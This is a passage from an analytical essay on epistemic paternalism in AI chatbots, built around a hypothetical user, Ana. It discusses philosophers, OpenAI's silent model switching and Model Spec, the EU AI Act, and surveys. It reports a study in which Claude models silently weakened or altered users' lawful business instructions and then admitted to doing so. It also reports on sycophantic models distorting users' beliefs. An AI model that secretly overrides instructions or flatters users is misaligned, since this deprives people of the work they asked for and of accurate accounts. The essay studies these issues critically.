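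*Epistemic paternalism* extends the idea to what people know and believe. In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman applied the term to people who control communication and "interpose their own judgment" instead of letting an audience use its own. A judge does this by keeping a defendant's criminal record from jurors who might give it too much weight. Under Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij's 2013 definition, an act is epistemically paternalistic if it interferes with a person's ability to access, collect and evaluate information as she sees fit, is done without consulting her, and is meant partly to improve her epistemic standing. Improving her epistemic standing roughly means giving her more true beliefs and fewer false ones. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks such acts can be justified, but only if there is good reason to expect everyone they affect to end up epistemically better off.

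### Four things a chatbot might do

Suppose Ana is talking to a chatbot that wants nothing from her and whose developer sincerely wants to protect her.

| What the chatbot does | Does it interfere with her inquiry? | Has she agreed? | What is the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her that herbs can't replace her tablets | Hardly | Yes, if she asked | More accurate beliefs |
| Refuses to write the best case for herbs | A little | No | Depends on the reason for refusing |
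| Switches to a more cautious model without telling her | Yes | No | Usually her safety |
| Hides the fact that her tablets can cause tiredness | Yes | No | To keep her taking them |

A correction adds to what Ana knows, and she can still read and believe whatever she likes. Correcting her would become interference only if the chatbot kept bringing up her tablets while she was trying to plan a holiday.

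Refusing to argue for herbs is harder to classify. She might want the argument so she can understand her friend. The refusal is paternalistic if the developer worries that she could be taken in, but it is meant to protect other people if the worry is that she will post the argument online. OpenAI has moved away from such refusals. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes a line from the company's rules for its models, "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that no idea is inherently off limits as long as the model isn't causing significant harm.

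The silent switch interferes with Ana because she chose one adviser and is now unknowingly relying on another. A model can also substitute its judgment for the user's without any switch. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that two parties had already agreed. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or changed the instructions without saying so in 42.8 per cent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for the other 13 models combined. When challenged over 65 of these changes, Claude admitted substituting its own judgment in about three-quarters of them. AlShikh co-founded a company that competes for the same business customers, and the requests concerned documents rather than anyone's beliefs. Still, a manager can't object to a contract change they haven't noticed, even if it was an improvement.

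Hiding the side effect seems the worst of the four, but it doesn't meet the strict definition of epistemic paternalism. Ana would end up knowing less, so the developer isn't trying to improve her epistemic standing. This is ordinary medical paternalism that works by controlling information. It would meet that definition only if the fact were likely to mislead her, as the criminal record might mislead a jury. For instance, she might hear of a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 and assume she will probably get it. But the chatbot could then tell her how rare it is.

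Emma Bullock questions whether epistemic paternalism is a distinct category. She imagines someone playing physics lectures to a sleeping woman who has no interest in physics. The woman wakes up understanding quantum mechanics but is no better off. If knowledge benefits people only by serving something else they care about, such as health, then epistemic paternalism is mostly ordinary paternalism. That seems roughly right for chatbots, since developers rarely want users to hold true beliefs for their own sake. They want to protect users' lives and money and to avoid lawsuits.

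### Buzzell's answer to the charge of paternalism

In *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*, a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, Buzzell (2023) asks whether democratic states act paternalistically when they defend their citizens against hostile information. Buzzell largely rejects the charge of paternalism, for three reasons.

Most such measures protect other people as well as the person they restrict. Some social networks ask users whether they have read an article before they share it, which mainly helps the people who would otherwise have received it. People also accept rules that will sometimes frustrate them, which Buzzell, following Dworkin, calls self-binding. For example, every honest advertiser gains from a ban on false advertising, though each might like an exception for itself. Most interventions are also too weak to replace anyone's judgment. A newspaper that declines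 a reader's letter doesn't stop him from publishing it elsewhere. Users couldn't sort through millions of posts unaided, so an algorithm that does it for them doesn't take that choice away.

Buzzell prefers to call most of this work stewardship. Stewardship has to be effective and have a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't need the extra justification that paternalism does. His main exception is AI. If people couldn't practically avoid relying on one language model, they couldn't avoid its makers' built-in judgments about safety and accuracy either, and a measure meant for users' own good could be paternalistic. He suggests making the rules transparent, giving the public a say in them, or breaking up the monopoly.

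No single company has that position today, so a dissatisfied user can go elsewhere. But if a company makes a silent switch or hides a fact from her, she won't know she has a reason to leave. In that respect, a company with many competitors can have the same power over her as a monopolist. Buzzell's test should therefore cover whether users can detect an intervention as well as whether they can avoid it.

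Buzzell's alternative to filtering borrows from the philosopher Arne Naess, who distinguished "shallow" ecology, which manages pollution within the existing economy, from "deep" ecology, which questions the arrangements that produce it. Shallow cognitive security identifies bad content and removes it. Buzzell thinks this tends to fail because a disinformation campaign can consist largely of true statements, and because clumsy removals destroy trust. When platforms suppressed discussion of where Covid-19 came from, they gave evidence to people who already believed governments were controlling speech. A deep approach would look for causes in the ownership, incentives and design of the systems people depend on. He recommends making careful changes, monitoring the results and revising the plan, as ecologists do when they restore a forest.

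When the supplement maker seeds the web with articles about its herb, a shallow defender blocks the articles, while a deep one asks why fake health magazines are profitable and why so little reliable information about the herb exists. The deep approach is even more useful in the case of the agreeable chatbot, where there is no hostile content to filter.

Under stewardship, someone still has to decide what a healthy information environment is, and changing its structure may affect far more people than blocking an article. Buzzell wants experts and civil society involved, but he assumes that in free countries the pursuit of security will not conflict with the health of the information environment. The record of governments gives some reason to doubt this. Calling an intervention stewardship can also hide what is wrong with it. A ministry that arranged for every chatbot to play down side effects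 could describe this as tending the environment, and Ana would be no better informed.

### The case for leaving people to judge

Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism makes the charge much harder to dismiss. She argues that it is wrong to substitute your own judgment for someone else's on a matter that is properly hers to decide, and that it matters little whether your motive is her welfare. In Shiffrin's example, a park ranger tells a climber that he may risk his own life but refuses him permission because his death would leave his spouse grief-stricken. The ranger is protecting another person but still treats the climber as unfit to weigh the climb against his own marriage. A chatbot that hid the side effect to spare Ana's sister some worry would insult Ana just as much as one that hid it for Ana's own sake. If Shiffrin is right, Buzzell can't answer the charge merely by pointing to benefits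 for others.

Thomas Scanlon took a similar idea further in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He argued that people who see themselves as autonomous could not accept the state's judgment about what to believe without considering the question themselves. He concluded that a government cannot justify restricting speech by saying it will give listeners false beliefs. Scanlon later gave up the principle as too strong, partly because it would rule out ordinary laws against deceptive advertising.

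A weaker version avoids that problem. Deception takes a decision away from the person deceived, so stopping it gives the decision back. On this view a developer may correct Ana, tell her who paid for an article and refuse to lie to her on a pharmacy's behalf, but it must not hide a relevant truth because it expects her to draw the wrong conclusion. This division seems right to me for competent adults, but it allows some harm. Some patients who learn that their tablets can cause tiredness will stop taking them, and a few of those patients may have strokes they would otherwise have avoided.

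Critics reply that nobody reasons alone. Ana can't run her own trial of a blood-pressure drug, and Elizabeth Fricker has argued that a person who relied only on herself would be paranoid or severely lacking in knowledge. So autonomy can't mean independence, but it might mean being able to choose whom to rely on, ask them for reasons and change one's mind about them. All of these are harder when an adviser conceals what it is doing.

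### Why neutrality is not on offer

Another reply comes from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who defend "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice. They argue that influence is unavoidable, so one may as well use it to do good. A school cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at the front of the counter, and whichever it puts there will sell better.

The point applies especially to chatbots. If Ana asks about her tablets, an answer that mentions preventing strokes before causing tiredness will probably make them sound more attractive than one that uses the reverse order. A complete list of side effects would also influence her, because most people would find forty entries alarming. Telling her to ask her doctor is advice too. A developer is therefore mistaken if it claims that its model has no influence on users, even if it trained the model to avoid taking positions,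 because avoiding them is itself a position the developer chose.

But it doesn't follow that every kind of influence is equally acceptable. Buzzell himself thinks the argument confuses influence with paternalistic coercion. The cafeteria must put the fruit somewhere, but it doesn't have to tell pupils that there is no cake. Likewise, a chatbot must present the facts in some order, but it doesn't have to hide any. A useful check from Thaler and Sunstein is that nobody should use a nudge they would be unwilling to defend in public. A developer could announce that its model mentions a drug's main benefit before its side effects, but announcing that the model conceals side effects from people who might be put off by them would defeat the purpose of concealing them.

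### Rights over one's own mind

Rights offer a different starting point because they belong to the person whose mind is at stake rather than to whoever defends it. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Governments may limit how people act on a religion or belief, for example to protect public safety, but they may not limit the freedom to think, even in an emergency. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that the right protects people from having to reveal their thoughts, from being punished for them and from "impermissible alteration" of them. He also thought states should create conditions in which people can think freely.

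"Impermissible" is hard to define. An absolute right can't be balanced against other interests, so it has to be fairly narrow, or ordinary advertising would violate it. Shaheed's report discusses consent, concealment, unequal power and harm as possible ways to distinguish manipulation from ordinary persuasion, but courts have decided very few cases. The right also binds primarily governments. Ana could object if the state forced a company to deceive her, but if the company did so on its own, she would have to argue that the state had failed to protect her.

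*Cognitive liberty* is a newer idea that grew out of debates about drugs and brain technology. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, in *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023), defines it as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. It includes the right to refuse interference and to change one's own mind by means others think unwise. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete data its headset had collected from a former senator's brain.

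The second half of cognitive liberty sets it apart from cognitive security. Suppose Ana wants an uncritical chatbot. A defender of her cognitive security might see a vulnerability, while a defender of her cognitive liberty would ask whether she understood what she was choosing. But Ana can consent to flattery in general and still not notice when it begins to change her view of her medication, so the right is less useful to her with a chatbot than with a brain scanner.

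Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

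The pharmacy's steered chatbot could well break this law, since stopping blood-pressure tablets can cause a stroke. The supplement maker in the seeded web neither supplies nor runs the chatbot, so consumer law is a better remedy. The agreeable chatbot is the difficult case. The ban covers a technique's effects as well as its objective, and the European Commission's guidelines extend it to systems that learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending this. But a regulator would still have to show that agreeing with a tired woman is a manipulative technique and not just a poor answer. The law also concerns behaviour, so it would not apply if Ana believed in the herbs but kept taking her tablets. Steinhardt's definition of cognitive security would still count this as a loss of control over her beliefs.

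These approaches put power in different hands:

| Approach | Who decides which influence is unacceptable | What Ana can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of thought | Courts | Challenge the state, or its failure to protect her |
| Cognitive liberty | Ana, at least for her own mind | Refuse an influence or choose it |
| AI Act | Lawmakers, then regulators and courts | Complain to a regulator |
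| Security framing | Whoever runs the defence | Appeal, if the defender allows it |

The security framing allows a faster response. A company can remove a planted article the same day, while a court may take years to decide what a right means. Rights are better for limiting what the defender may do in the meantime. The two are therefore compatible, as in a hospital, where security staff can block an intruder without asking anyone but can't read patients' records out of curiosity. The security framing lacks an account of the user's own claims against her protector, and this has to come from somewhere else.

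### OpenAI's more cautious model

OpenAI tried something close to the silent switch in 2025. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. A week later OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, whichever model the user had picked. In late September, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering their more emotional messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if asked.

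Many angry users said that they had paid for one model and were getting another, and that OpenAI was treating adults like children. Some were also attached to GPT-4o, whose agreeable manner was one of the company's concerns. There is a case for switching models without the user's choice, since someone in the middle of a delusion may be very unlikely to choose a more sceptical one. But if users have to ask which model they are talking to, they must first suspect that it has changed.

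John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* contains a good test for such cases. Mill says a bystander may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the bystander should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. By that standard, OpenAI could reasonably switch models for someone who seemed suicidal or manic. It had much less reason to do so for a subscriber writing a sad poem, and a visible notice with a way to switch back would have respected her better. But software has to distinguish these users from a few messages, and when real crises are rare, most of the people it interrupts won't be in one.

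OpenAI responded by sorting users by age. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a principle of treating adult users like adults. In October he wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health and would now relax the restrictions. He also promised erotica for verified adults from December, but OpenAI postponed it. In January 2026 the company began to predict users' ages from signals such as when and how they used their accounts, and to apply extra protections to anyone it judged to be under 18. Adults it misjudged could prove their age with a selfie.

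Age is a defensible criterion for paternalism, because most people accept more of it towards children. But it is a poor substitute for Mill's other exceptions, since Allan Brooks was an adult when he spent three weeks believing that he had discovered a new mathematics. It also reduces privacy, because the company has to monitor all users closely enough to work out which ones are adults before it can leave those adults alone.

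### Human agency in the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of developers (businesses that build products on its models), and then those of users. To "avoid being paternalistic", the company puts as many rules as it can at the lowest level, where context alone can override them. It also prohibits using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy.

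For Ana, the ranking matters more than the principles. The pharmacy chain is a developer, so its instructions outrank hers. The ban on manipulation covers every product, but OpenAI commits to transparency about important rules only in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages other businesses to do the same and trusts that those with overly restrictive rules will lose customers. This works when a chatbot refuses to discuss medicines, since customers will notice, but not when it quietly leaves something out.

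The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives users' agency a more prominent place. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't address. It lists human agency among five core values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that it may take a side if asked. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

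In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines her agency by substituting its own judgment for hers, "risking paternalism or worse". The model may raise facts she has overlooked or suggest that she think again before sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

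This is a stricter standard than some philosophers set. Ahlstrom-Vij allows that a person may benefit from an unrequested improvement if she would have wanted it once she knew the relevant facts. Under the Spec, a model that thinks she would want the improvement may raise it with her, but may not go ahead without discussing it. Switching models without telling the user is hard to reconcile with this standard, even though the Spec governs how a model behaves and not which model OpenAI runs.

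Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A more useful example might be one in which Ana tells the chatbot never to mention side effects because reading about them makes her anxious. If it then leaves them out, it respects her wishes, though the same omission would have been objectionable without her instruction. A month later she asks why she is always tired. I think the chatbot should say that the answer may involve a side effect and ask whether she wants to hear it, since she gave the instruction before she had a reason to want the information.

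The Model Spec leaves final authority with OpenAI. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI wants AI that more people can "help shape", and argues that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does so that they can question it. OpenAI has invited the public to say where they disagree with the new version. Users can comment on the rules, but they can't vote on them or appeal to anyone outside the company, so their agency depends on OpenAI continuing to value it.

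### What protection people accept

Many people say they want protection from false information, though they disagree about who should provide it. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 55 per cent of Americans wanted the government to restrict false information online even if this limited freedom of information, and 65 per cent wanted technology companies to do so. Seventy per cent of Democrats but only 39 per cent of Republicans favoured government action. Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues (2023) showed 2,564 Americans hypothetical posts containing falsehoods about elections, vaccines, the Holocaust and climate change. Most respondents chose to remove the posts, particularly when the consequences were severe, but they were more reluctant to suspend the accounts that posted them.

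These answers are about what strangers post, so they mostly measure support for protecting other people. Shagun Jhaver and Amy Zhang asked 984 American adults whether platforms should moderate hateful, violent and sexual content for everyone or let users adjust their own settings. Those who thought such content harmed others were more likely to want the platform to decide, and those who strongly supported free speech were more likely to want personal settings. This resembles the distinction philosophers draw between harm to others and harm to oneself. Most conversations with a chatbot are private, which suggests that people would want more personal control there than on a social network, though a survey about posts can't confirm this.

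How a measure works also affects whether people accept it. When Lucia Reisch and Cass Sunstein surveyed six European countries about nudges, majorities supported most of them, including calorie labels and healthier cafeteria layouts. Support was much weaker for subliminal cinema messages discouraging smoking and overeating, though their aim was just as benevolent. People seem to mind being influenced in ways they can't notice, which is also the best objection to switching models without telling users.

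Protests are a less reliable guide than surveys to what users want. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Most users were on the free version and could not have chosen GPT-4o, so the figure does not show that the protesters were a tiny minority.

What people do with chatbots also differs from what they say they want. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people treat a model as an all-knowing authority on personal questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, this became more common between 2023 and 2026, and younger users did it more. The researchers then analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people and showed them the results. Many had not realised how often they handed such judgments to AI and were unhappy to find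 out.

Fifty-two volunteers are too few to represent everyone, and people who donate their chat histories may be unusually thoughtful about them. But the method is promising because it protects people by giving them information about themselves. Nobody overruled the participants or decided for them how much reliance was too much. Cheng and colleagues similarly suggest changing models' answers to support a person's own deliberation.

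Satisfaction ratings are a worse guide. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), which summarizes the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, reports that people rate potentially disempowering conversations highly. But ratings fell below average when there were signs that Claude had actually distorted someone's values or actions, and some of these users expressed regret. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave good ratings. A company that relied on complaints would therefore probably not hear from Ana, though it would hear from people who regretted sending a message Claude had written for them.

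A developer could address part of this problem by asking users in advance. When Ana opens an account, the developer could offer a setting under which the chatbot challenges her health claims even if she seems annoyed, and tells her whenever it changes to a more cautious model. If she accepts, she has consented to later challenges, much as a man who gives a friend his car keys before a party has agreed that the friend may refuse to return them if he gets drunk. She should be able to turn the setting off, perhaps after a day's delay so that she doesn't do it while she is annoyed. Some of the people who most need the setting will decline it. For adults who understand the offer, that is a drawback of letting them decide, and the developer can still have the chatbot correct them when they are wrong.
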